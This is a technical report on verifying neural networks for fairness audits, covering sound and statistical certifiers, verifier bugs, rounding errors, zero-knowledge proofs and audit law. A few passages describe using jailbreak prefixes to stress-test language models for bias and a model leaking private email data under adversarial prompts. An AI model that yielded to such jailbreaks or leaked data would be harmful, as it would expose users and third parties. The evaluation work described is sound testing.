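Cohen and colleagues certified classifiers for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly and provably still classifies correctly after any change within the given distance. A distance of 1 allows one pixel to change from black to white in one colour channel, or 100 pixels to change by a tenth as much each.

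| Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy of g | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% within a distance of 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% within a distance of 1, and 19% within 2 |
| 1 | 44% | 12% within a distance of 3 |

These certificates apply to g, not to f, so they help an auditor only if the company uses g, which means running f many times for each decision. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) rejects smoothing for language models because the certificates don't apply to the original model and because smoothing increases computation by orders of magnitude. Researchers are still working on the idea. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues use a form of smoothing to certify that changes such as swapped synonyms do not alter a language model's answer.

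Smoothing is also awkward to use for fairness. If the protected attribute is coded 0 or 1, a certificate has to cover a distance of 1. With σ = 0.5, this requires f to give the same output on more than 97.7 per cent of the noisy copies. If the other features also run from 0 to 1, noise of that size hides much of the difference between applicants.

### A probabilistic mode for large networks

The NNV3 toolbox, whose fairness verifier issues sound certificates for individual applicants, also has a probabilistic mode for networks that are too large for sound analysis. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. NNV3 first searches for a violation at random. If it finds none, it proceeds in three steps:

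1. It trains a simpler model to imitate the network.
2. It measures the imitation's errors on a fresh random sample and uses them to build a set that should contain the network's outputs.
3. It checks whether this set overlaps the forbidden outputs.

With at least 99.9 per cent confidence, the set contains the network's output for at least 99.9 per cent of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution. This guarantee took 9,230 samples per property, a number that follows from the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. If every sampled output had to fall inside the set, about 6,900 would be enough, and allowing one to fall outside raises the number to 9,230.

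Tumlin and colleagues tried three of the benchmark's 72 properties, and NNV3 certified each in 111 to 132 seconds. NNV3 reports these results as "UNSAT", the same word it uses for a sound proof. An auditor therefore has to know which mode produced the answer, because with sampling up to 0.1 per cent of inputs may have outputs outside the set, and some of those outputs may be forbidden.

That exception is serious if an attacker is looking for inputs that break the network, since attackers do not choose inputs at random. Bastani and colleagues say their own sampling method cannot verify robustness for this reason. The NNV3 result is better read as a limit on accidental failures.

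### Bias in language models

Sampling is the main way to get any guarantee about a large language model. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this purpose called LLMCert-B. It starts with a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as requests to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in a given profession. It puts the same random text in front of each prompt, collects the answers and uses a separate program to judge whether they show bias.

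The tool repeats this with 50 random prefixes and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval from the number of unbiased results. A prefix can be a random string, a mixture of jailbreaks (instructions written to get around a model's safety training), or a jailbreak with noise added to its internal representation. The third type requires access to the model.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested nine models on 250 prompt sets about gender and 48 about race. The table gives average bounds on the share of unbiased results in the gender tests.

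| Model | No prefix | Random prefix | Mixture of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.8% | 93–100% | 91–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The tests without a prefix hardly separate them, while the jailbreak mixtures reveal large differences.

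The highest scores are the maximum possible with 50 prefixes. If all 50 results are unbiased, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/50), or 93 per cent, so a certificate of 93 to 100 per cent is compatible with bias in one answer set out of 15. Raising the lower limit to 99.9 per cent would take about 3,700 prefixes, all with unbiased results. Since 50 prefixes take one to two minutes, each certificate would then take one to two and a half hours.

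The program that judges the answers is a larger source of doubt. In the gender tests, it agreed with human judgement in only 76 per cent of cases, and the confidence interval does not account for its errors. It also counts a refusal to answer as unbiased, which improved the results of GPT-4, Claude and the Llama models in some tests.

Each certificate covers one set of prompts and one way of generating prefixes. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing these prompt distributions, so that auditors can reuse and change them. In one test, the image-reading model Qwen-VL gave unsafe driving advice at least 90 per cent of the time for right turns in the rain. In another, with 95 per cent confidence, Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information when given adversarial prompts.

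The second test combined sampling with proof. For each sampled prompt, a verifier called Beaver computed guaranteed limits over all the answers the model might generate. Only the inference from those prompts to the whole distribution was statistical.

### Rare violations and scale

The main objection to all these methods is that they miss rare violations. The *Lumos* paper argues that some failures are inevitable when a model accepts almost any text, so proving that none exist is unrealistic. It also argues that white-box verifiers do not scale to such models and need parameters that companies keep private. It concludes that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees achievable in practice.

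A low failure rate can still mean many failures. If a large language model gives ten million answers a day and one in 10,000 is biased, it produces about 1,000 biased answers daily. A rate measured on one kind of prompt is also weak evidence of the rate on another, as the jailbreak results show.

The argument is weaker for a small credit model, where a verifier can find a violation that random tests miss. Even there, sampling can give a tighter limit on the violation rate. For the largest German Credit network, FairQuant left 0.19 per cent of the domain undecided. If 50,000 random tests on such a network found no violation, the limit would be 0.006 per cent, about 30 times lower. However, FairQuant's certificate is certain and identifies which applicants it covers.

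An auditor with white-box access can combine proof and sampling by sampling only from the applicants the verifier left undecided. For that network, there are more than 800 billion such possible applicants. If the auditor tested 50,000 of them and found no violation, then with 95 per cent confidence at most about 50 million of the undecided applicants could face bias. The proof would still cover all applicants outside the undecided group.

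## Tests of whether sound verifiers are sound in practice

A sound verifier's certificate is a proof only if the verifier's program works correctly. Researchers prove soundness for an algorithm that calculates with exact real numbers, but an audit relies on a program that may contain bugs. Both the verifier and the model it checks also round most of the numbers they compute. Several groups have tested how much these bugs and rounding errors matter.

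### Planted violations

A false certificate may go unnoticed if nobody finds a violation. In the 2023 verification competition, the solver Marabou certified every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no entrant found a violation in any of them. The certificates later turned out to be unsound because of an issue in how Marabou used an external solver. ACT's 200 certificates in 2026 were for the same benchmark.

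In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe the Marabou case and propose testing verifiers on problems known to have a violation. They trained 26 small networks on random data with 10 to 75 input features. For each network, they chose ten inputs, picked a point close to each, and trained the network to misclassify those points but otherwise resist attack. They kept a planted violation only if two strong search methods failed to find it, which left 206. They also added 260 ordinary problems so that developers could not assume every problem had a violation.

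Any certificate for one of the 206 problems is false. Each verifier had 100 seconds per problem.

| Verifier | False certificates | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 of 206 | Average pooling |
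| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | Tanh and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | None |

The false certificates were concentrated in a few networks. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT issued theirs for the same two networks, one with nine planted violations and the other with one. Marabou's were for three networks with ten planted violations each. The results therefore reflect a few specific mistakes, and the percentages are a poor estimate of how often each verifier is wrong in general.

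α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both used a library called auto_LiRPA to compute their bounds. Average pooling slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. In the numbers 1 to 6, a window of three that moves one place at a time gives the averages 2, 3, 4 and 5. If it moves three places at a time, it gives only 2 and 5. The library assumed that the window always moved by its own width, and gave no warning when a network used a different step. Its bounds could therefore be wrong for the network that the user had supplied.

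Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the error. Both verifiers now use the corrected version. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in its connection to the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

The shared library also weakens the common check of comparing two verifiers' results. An auditor who used NeuralSAT to check one of α,β-CROWN's false certificates could have got the same wrong answer from the same code.

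The clean results for PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou are only modest evidence of soundness. Neither supports the transformers, so each was tested on 186 problems instead of 206. Neither issued any certificates on the ordinary problems for networks with average pooling or tanh, so the absence of false certificates for those networks is little evidence that the verifiers handle them soundly.

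Zhou and colleagues also measured how large a verifier's mistake has to be before the benchmark exposes it. They deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the networks. When they shrank the ranges of the inputs and neurons, the first false certificate appeared only after a reduction of 26 to 50 per cent. When they made the verifiers discard random subproblems unchecked, the first false certificate appeared only once 38 to 45 per cent of the new subproblems were discarded at each step.

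The planted violations lie within 2 per cent of the edge of the allowed region, so shrinking the input range even slightly excludes them. The broken verifiers probably issued no false certificates at first only because the rest of the problem was too hard to settle in the time allowed. A verifier with a serious mistake can therefore pass this benchmark by running out of time.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

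The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 60 problems. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it and α,β-CROWN received one, while Vibecheck, PyRAT and CORA received none. Across the whole main track, Ladner and colleagues report these numbers of incorrect results:

| Verifier | Incorrect results | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 different benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification |
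| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All on SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on detecting shifts in data |
| SobolBox | 2 | Both on image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five verifiers had none. These totals include both false certificates and reported violations with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they are not a count of unsound proofs. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes part of its poor result to a late programming error that made its counterexamples invalid. He has since corrected the error.

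SobolBox's two penalties on the image-generation benchmark were probably for false certificates. The leading verifiers found 12 violations there, while SobolBox found ten, and the penalties were for other answers. False certificates would fit its design, because it certifies properties by sampling.

Even on the sentence classifier, a small network with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, about 8 per cent of NeuralSAT's answers were incorrect. Over the whole track, about one in 29 of NeuralSAT's answers was wrong, compared with about one in 3,165 of α,β-CROWN's.

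The counts depend on the 2026 tolerance rule described earlier, which requires a counterexample's input to be exact but allows a small error in its output. Exact inputs matter for fairness properties, because if a property requires two applicants to have identical incomes, a pair whose incomes differ slightly doesn't violate it. The organisers ignore the output the verifier reported and run the network themselves in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. They allow a small error so that they don't penalise a verifier whose arithmetic differs slightly from theirs.

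Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their own run of the network also involves rounding. A counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one computer and invalid on another. The rule makes the competition's verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on the software that runs the network.

### The ideal model and the deployed program

Most computers store real numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The common double-precision format has 53 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but only even numbers just above that.

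Szász and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. The first addition should give 2⁵³ + 1, but the computer cannot represent this number and rounds it to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ then leaves 0. If the computer instead calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it gets the correct answer, 1. In single precision, which many neural networks use, the same error occurs at 2²⁴, about 17 million.

A neural network adds up many numbers, and the order in which it adds them can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once. On parallel hardware, the order may change from one run to the next. A network with fixed weights can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input.

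Careful verifiers already protect their own calculations against rounding by using interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For 2⁵³ + 1, this gives a range from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves a range from 0 to 2. That range contains both the correct answer, 1, and the rounded answer, 0. But if the verifier subtracts 2⁵³ from itself before adding 1, nothing needs rounding and the range contains only 1. This range correctly bounds the ideal sum but excludes the 0 that a deployed program may produce.

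Szász and colleagues proved this observation formally. They showed that if a program may add numbers in any order, then for some inputs and some order chosen by the verifier, the program's result can fall outside the verifier's interval. The theorem covers simple sums, so the problem also affects neural networks, which contain them. It also applies to methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly, which reduce to interval arithmetic in this case. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because it only makes the result more accurate for the ideal model, not the deployed one.

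Choosing a safe order of addition is also difficult. A verifier could use the order that gives the lowest possible output, but Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard, and they prove that simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first can fail. Bound propagation becomes sound for the deployed program if that program always uses the same order and the verifier exactly matches its order, precision and rounding.

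Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a counterexample in single precision. The computed value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A lender that used this function could give a very slightly lower score to an applicant with a very slightly higher income.

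The effect of rounding on fairness depends on whether the order of operations is fixed. If a model gives the protected attribute zero weight and always adds in the same order, two applicants who differ only in that attribute get identical scores. If the order can vary, the same applicant submitted twice may get different decisions when the score is within a rounding error of the cutoff. An exact certificate for the ideal model does not rule out this or any other difference that comes only from rounding.

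### How often rounding changes the answer

Rounding seldom seems to matter for ordinary models. In the study with the SoftSign example, researchers translated existing verification problems into C programs and reproduced violations for 206 of the 208 properties known to fail. For the other two, the violations in the original problem did not occur in the C program.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had built with unusual care. It used exact fractions, and its code was formally verified, meaning that a computer-checked proof showed it met its specification. However, the specification assumed that the network also calculated with real numbers.

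The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on how quickly the gap between two classes' scores can change. If the winning class leads each of the others by more than Lε, every input within distance ε gets the same decision. This method is incomplete because L is usually an overestimate. Murray wanted to know whether the overestimate was large enough to offset rounding errors.

Verifiers that are sound in theory are not always sound in practice. Murray easily found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the 0.141 to 0.3 normally used to test these models. When the networks used less precise 16-bit numbers, there were false certificates at distances of up to 9 × 10⁻³.

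At the normal distances, Murray searched for ordinary images that would refute a certificate and found none for any test image. The search was incomplete, so it does not prove that none exists. Murray concludes that the certifier is sound in a practical sense for these models because their rounding errors happen to be tiny, though the certifier never checks that they are. Networks can also be built to mislead verifiers, and every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested wrongly certified at least one such network.

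### How complete and incomplete verifiers fail

Both kinds of verifier can issue false certificates, but complete verifiers have more places where mistakes can occur. Most begin with the same bound propagation as incomplete ones, so they inherit its errors, such as the average-pooling error. They also need code to split problems and track the pieces, and many depend on an external solver, as Marabou did. Szász and colleagues note that earlier research found numerical errors in such solvers, and that verifiers based only on sound bound propagation do not have this weakness.

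Complete verifiers also leave less margin for rounding error. Suppose a property requires a score to stay positive, and the score's lowest value is 10⁻⁹. An exact verifier correctly certifies the ideal model, but a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ could make the deployed model's score negative. An incomplete verifier whose bound is too low by 0.01 cannot decide this case. It certifies the property only if the score stays above 0.01, and that margin would absorb the error. As Murray's counterexamples show, such a margin usually helps but is not a guarantee.

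Certificates for the hardest problems are the most difficult to cross-check, because when only one verifier can settle a problem, no other program can confirm its answer. An incomplete verifier leaves more of these problems undecided, and an undecided result is less useful but cannot mislead anyone.

A simpler verifier has less code that can go wrong, but it can still have errors. SuperSimple, the incomplete baseline with no exhaustive search, received 14 penalties in 2026, while the much more complex Vibecheck and PyRAT received none.

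One safeguard that needs little computation works for both kinds. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that each neuron's value falls within the bounds the verifier computed. A value outside its bounds reveals a mistake even when the final property holds. The samples can still miss mistakes, and ACT itself received ten penalties.

### Proofs that another program can check

A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. The auditor then has to trust only the checker.

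The small fair lender from the beginning of the report has a short proof of this kind. Its score is h − 2.5 for one group and h − 2.2 for the other, where h is a whole number, so a flip requires h to be at least 2.2 and at most 2.5. The proof has two cases:

- If h ≤ 2, adding h − 2.2 ≥ 0 and 2 − h ≥ 0 gives −0.2 ≥ 0, which is false.
- If h ≥ 3, adding 2.5 − h ≥ 0 and h − 3 ≥ 0 gives −0.5 ≥ 0, which is also false.

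Every whole number falls into one of the two cases, so no flip exists. The checker only has to confirm the split and do two additions, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. For a ReLU network, the cases are combinations of active and inactive neurons, and each one needs its own contradiction. A search that examined a million cases may produce a proof with a million contradictions. Checking a contradiction is simpler than finding it, but the total amount of checking can still grow exponentially.

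Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods work with a particular verifier, so these methods cannot test most of the others. Ladner and colleagues cite a growing body of research, including work by NeuralSAT's developers, and say that requiring proofs for certificates is a longer-term goal of the competition.

A proof that passes a checker can be valid but about the wrong network if the checker and the verifier make the same mistake in interpreting a pooling layer. Unless the proof models floating-point arithmetic, it also applies only to an idealized network that computes in exact arithmetic.

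### Certifiers that allow for rounding

Murray's own certifier addresses the second limit. It keeps the ideal network's Lipschitz constant, L, then calculates how far rounding could move the deployed network's scores within distance ε of the input. It certifies an input only if the winning class leads by enough to cover both Lε and the possible rounding error. It also rules out numbers too large for the computer to represent.

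The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory behind this method. Murray developed the proofs with generative AI, but Rocq checks each step regardless of who wrote it. People still have to confirm that the definitions and assumptions describe real networks correctly, and Murray audited these by hand.

The program that issues the certificates is a separate Python implementation that nobody has formally verified. Tobler and colleagues' earlier program is formally verified but, unlike this one, does not account for rounding in the network. It also calculates L with exact fractions, which is prohibitively slow for large networks. Murray uses ordinary double precision and tracks the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster and provably never underestimates the quantities L depends on.

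Once the program has calculated L, it processes each input in milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Murray certified entire test sets, including one with 500,000 records from a physics dataset. Allowing for rounding eliminated few certificates on most models. It eliminated more on a classifier for small colour photographs, but measuring the network in higher precision before deployment recovered most of the lost certificates.

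ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for floating-point rounding, was more than ten times slower in Murray's comparison. At single precision, its standard GPU version certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers because its allowance for rounding was so large.

Murray's method covers fully connected networks with ReLU and a few similar activation functions, but not sigmoid or tanh. It proves local robustness, and Murray did not test it on fairness. As with randomised smoothing, a certificate for a protected attribute coded 0 or 1 would have to cover a distance of 1. That is more than three times the largest distance in the three original image experiments, so the overestimate in L could be a serious obstacle.

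Developers can also change the deployed model's arithmetic. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Developers can bound the rounding error in a model that uses them, so sound verification of the deployed program is possible.

### Verifying the program itself

The most direct approach is to verify the network's code as ordinary software, including every rounding step. Many tools already do this for other C programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of them on 912 small programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program.

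On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong answer for 3 per cent, and left the rest undecided, so roughly one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Some did not fully support functions such as tanh, but supplying the code for those functions helped little.

These tools reason about the arithmetic a computer actually performs, so in principle they avoid the gap between the ideal model and the deployed one. In practice, they made far more mistakes than the best neural network verifiers, on networks that were usually much smaller. Most of them improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, after the researchers released an earlier version of the benchmark.

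## What an auditor can conclude from each answer

Even a correct certificate helps an audit only if it covers the property being audited. The main laws on auditing hiring and lending models require statistics or documentation, and outside auditors often cannot see a model's parameters.

### What the law asks for

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to help choose whom to hire or promote. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that an independent auditor has to test the software for disparate impact before its first use and every year after that. The employer has to publish a summary. A practice has disparate impact if it puts one group at a disadvantage, even if it looks neutral. The auditor therefore needs group statistics, and an individual fairness certificate would not meet the requirement. The law firm Ogletree Deakins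 notes that employers do not have to act on the result.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance website. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the law as still in effect in August 2026.

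The EU's AI Act relies more on documentation. Systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for hiring and credit assessment, must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market and again after any substantial change. Cen and Alur list safety, transparency, human oversight and data among the requirements. Either the company that makes the system or an outside body carries out the assessment, depending on the case. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) contrasts the technical documentation the Act requires with an outside audit by query, which produces a statistical verdict.

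These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

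Neither law requires a formal proof. A company could include a certificate in its technical documentation, but the certificate's value as evidence would depend on the assessor and on those standards.

One practical advantage of certificates over group statistics is that they need no personal data. An auditor who compares approval rates by race has to know the applicants' races. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same amendment widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A verifier for individual fairness needs only the model and the list of valid inputs.

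Poor data can also make an audit's statistics inaccurate. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage. The error in the estimated gaps between groups could rise sharply when the data holder had anonymised the records or cut them down to protect privacy.

### How much access auditors get

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that outside audits of the leading AI systems had relied mainly on queries, and argues that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test questions can change those answers without fixing the underlying fault. The paper also points out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a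 black-box system without further assumptions.

Random sampling can still put an upper bound on how common violations are, under the modest assumption that future applications resemble the sampled ones.

Cen and Alur reply that every auditor should get at least query access. An answer to a query is direct evidence of what the system does, while evidence from source code or training data is less conclusive. The same test still works after the company rebuilds its model, and it exposes no trade secrets. Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always enough, because queries cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

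The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny required, and Cen and Alur want a minimum level of access, with more where the evidence calls for it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites work supporting the similar view that the access needed varies with the type of research. It also cites a case in which internal access brought little benefit. Probes that read a language model's internal state were only weakly better at detecting deception than black-box ones.

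For individual fairness the benefit is larger, because none of the verifiers discussed here can run without the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to give auditors safe access to them. Auditors can work in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors do at plants. They can sign confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. Or they can send their programs to the company's servers through an interface that runs them on the model without letting anyone copy it. The last arrangement suits a verifier well, because the auditor needs only its answer and any bias instance it finds. But the auditor has to trust that the company ran the program on the model it uses for real decisions.

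### Zero-knowledge certificates

Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The company publishes a commitment to its model, which is a short string that reveals nothing about the weights. The company cannot later match that string to different weights. It then runs the verifier privately and publishes a proof that the committed model passed. Forging a proof for a model that failed would take an infeasible amount of computation.

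In *FairProof*, Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built such a system for small ReLU networks. It gives each customer a decision and a radius. The radius is meant to show that anyone whose unprotected features lie within that distance of the customer's would get the same decision, whatever their sex or race.

FairProof finds the radius by fixing the protected attribute at one value and searching outwards from the customer until it reaches the decision boundary. It repeats the search for every other value and reports the shortest distance. Proving exact distances takes a lot of computation, so FairProof measures the distance to the flat surface that contains each piece of the boundary. This distance is never longer than the distance to the piece itself, so the reported radius can be too small but not too large for any value of the attribute.

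However, the published algorithm never compares the decisions for different values of the protected attribute. Suppose a lender approves applicants when h + 2a is above 3, where h is years in the job and a is the protected attribute. The lender refuses a customer with h = 2 if a = 0 and approves them if a = 1. In both cases the boundary is one year away, so the algorithm reports a radius of 1, although changing a alone reverses the decision. The company could close this gap by also proving that the customer gets the same decision for every value of a, which takes one more run of the network per value.

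*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) proves group fairness on the decisions a company actually makes. Each customer sends the auditor a commitment to their application and the company's answer. Later the company proves that the gap in approval rates over all these records is below a limit. The auditor picks a random sample of records, and the company must prove that the model it committed to produced those answers. With 7,600 records checked, a company that misstated the gap by one percentage point would have about a five in a billion chance of escaping detection, and one that misstated it by a quarter of a point would have a 0.9 per cent chance. The guarantee assumes that customers are real people who report their details truthfully, and that nobody colludes.

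OATH lets a company meet the limit by setting a different cutoff for each group. If a customer's score lies between two cutoffs and does not depend on the protected attribute, changing that attribute changes the decision. The company could therefore hold a valid OATH certificate for a model that violates individual fairness.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the gap in approval rates without running the model on any records. It uses the model's weights and summary statistics about each group, such as average income, and it handled a network with 47 million parameters in under six minutes. But every limit reported for the paper's trained models is above 1, and a gap between two rates can never exceed 1, so the limits don't rule out any possible gap. For one income network, the true gap was 0.138 and the limit was 98.37. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge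 the problem and suggest using the number as a score for comparing models of the same design.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which has the most direct link to the verifiers in earlier sections because it is built on CROWN's linear bounds. The company searches for good bounds outside the proof, where computation takes fewer resources, and proves only that the bounds it found are valid. For a curve such as the sigmoid, it has to prove that a straight line stays above the curve over a whole interval. If the line falls below the curve anywhere, it also does so at one end of the interval or at a point where the two have the same slope. There are at most two points of equal slope, so four checks are enough.

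| System | What the proof covers | What outsiders learn | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One customer and similar people | The network's general design and the length of the search | About 70 seconds per customer, for a network with two tiny hidden layers |
| OATH | The gap in approval rates among real customers | Group sizes and a limit on the model's size | About 0.25 seconds per customer and 83 minutes per audit, for logistic regression |
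| FairZK | An upper limit on the gap, usually too high to be useful | The network's layout and the score | 343 seconds for 47 million parameters |
| PANDA | Local robustness at one input | The network's layout | 226 to 334 seconds per input for 2.9 million parameters |

CROWN alone took less than half a second on the networks in the last row, so the proof made certification several hundred times slower. Like CROWN, PANDA is incomplete. Its proofs apply to a calculation with rounded numbers, so the certified model differs from the deployed one. The code that Zhong and colleagues tested used versions of the cryptography that do not hide the weights. They estimate that hiding them would increase the proving time by a small constant factor.

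Bank supervision is one possible use. *ZK-SR117* (2026), named after US guidance on how banks should manage their models, describes proofs of the gap in approval rates for 32,768 real mortgage applications. The proofs covered the applications in 32 batches, each taking under four seconds, and the result was within 0.003 of the true gap in the held-out data. The gap is again a group statistic, which is much closer to what Local Law 144 requires than an individual fairness certificate.

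If a company publishes no certificate, outsiders cannot tell whether the verifier found bias, was inconclusive or never ran.

### What "undecided" tells an auditor

An undecided result doesn't prove that a model is fair or that it is biased, but it can still be evidence about which it is. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the verifier reaches a definite answer for fair models and how often it does so for biased ones.

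Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 models, of which 20 per cent are fair. The verifier certifies half of the fair ones and makes no errors. That leaves 100 fair models undecided. The number of undecided biased models depends on how good the search for violations is:

| Biased models in which the verifier finds a violation | Fair and undecided | Biased and undecided | Chance that an undecided model is fair |
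|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 100 | 560 | 0.15 |
| None | 100 | 800 | 0.11 |

In general, if a share p of models are fair, the verifier certifies a share c of those, and it finds violations in a share v of the rest, then the chance that an undecided model is fair is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − v)].

Let p be the probability, before the verifier runs, that the model satisfies the property. Let c be the probability that the verifier certifies a model that satisfies the property, and v the probability that it finds a violation in a model that doesn't. An undecided answer raises the auditor's estimate above p if v is greater than c, lowers it if v is less than c, and leaves it unchanged if the two are equal. An undecided answer can therefore count in a model's favour when the verifier has a strong search for violations, and against it when the verifier only tries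 to certify.

When a verifier certifies more of the fair models, an undecided answer becomes stronger evidence of bias. If it certified 90 per cent of the fair models instead of half, only 20 fair models would remain undecided. If it still found violations in 30 per cent of the biased models, the chance that an undecided model was fair would fall from 0.15 to 0.03.

The chances also depend on the starting share of fair models, and 20 per cent may be too high. Of the 25 networks in the Fairify benchmark, at most one was fair in the original tests. If only 4 per cent of models are fair, the chance in the top row drops from 0.56 to 0.17.

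Auditors rarely know these rates. They can estimate c by running the verifier on models that are fair by construction, and v by running it on models with known violations. For example, PyFair certified two of five networks that ignored age. But five networks are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the models that companies submit may be harder or easier to verify than the test models. If regulators let undecided models pass, companies would have a reason to submit models that are hard to verify, which would make past rates a poor guide.

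### The cost of each mistake

Someone still has to decide what happens to an undecided model. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the law presumes that a model is fair, undecided models pass, and in the example between 80 and 800 biased models would go into use. If the company has to prove fairness, undecided models fail, so none of those biased models would go into use, but 100 fair models would also be rejected.

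The better rule depends on how much harm each mistake does. If an undecided model has a 0.56 probability of being fair, letting it pass makes sense only if approving a biased model does less than 1.25 times as much harm as blocking a fair one. At a probability of 0.15, approving a biased model would have to do less than about a fifth as much harm, which seems unlikely for a lender that makes thousands of decisions a day. An auditor with more time can also leave the model undecided and investigate further.

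A false certificate is usually the most harmful mistake, because it gives people a reason to stop looking for bias. Even a low error rate can matter when most models are biased. If the verifier in the example wrongly certified 1 per cent of the biased models, it would issue eight false certificates alongside 100 true ones, so about 7 per cent of all certificates would be wrong. If only 4 per cent of models were fair, nearly a third would be wrong. A falsely reported violation does much less damage, since it is easy to check.

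A missed violation does harm mainly when someone concludes from the lack of a finding that the model is fair. The amount of harm depends on how many real applicants the bias affects. The remedy is a better search for instances of bias, because making the verifier better at certifying fair models does not expose biased ones.

If the verifier returns no answer, the audit takes longer, which costs the company money if it has to wait for approval. The auditor can still sample the undecided part of the domain, ask the company for a simpler model or let the verifier run longer.

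An exact verifier is therefore the better choice when the model is small and the parties need a definite yes or no, as in a legal dispute. It is also better when fairness depends on features being whole numbers, as it did for the small lender.

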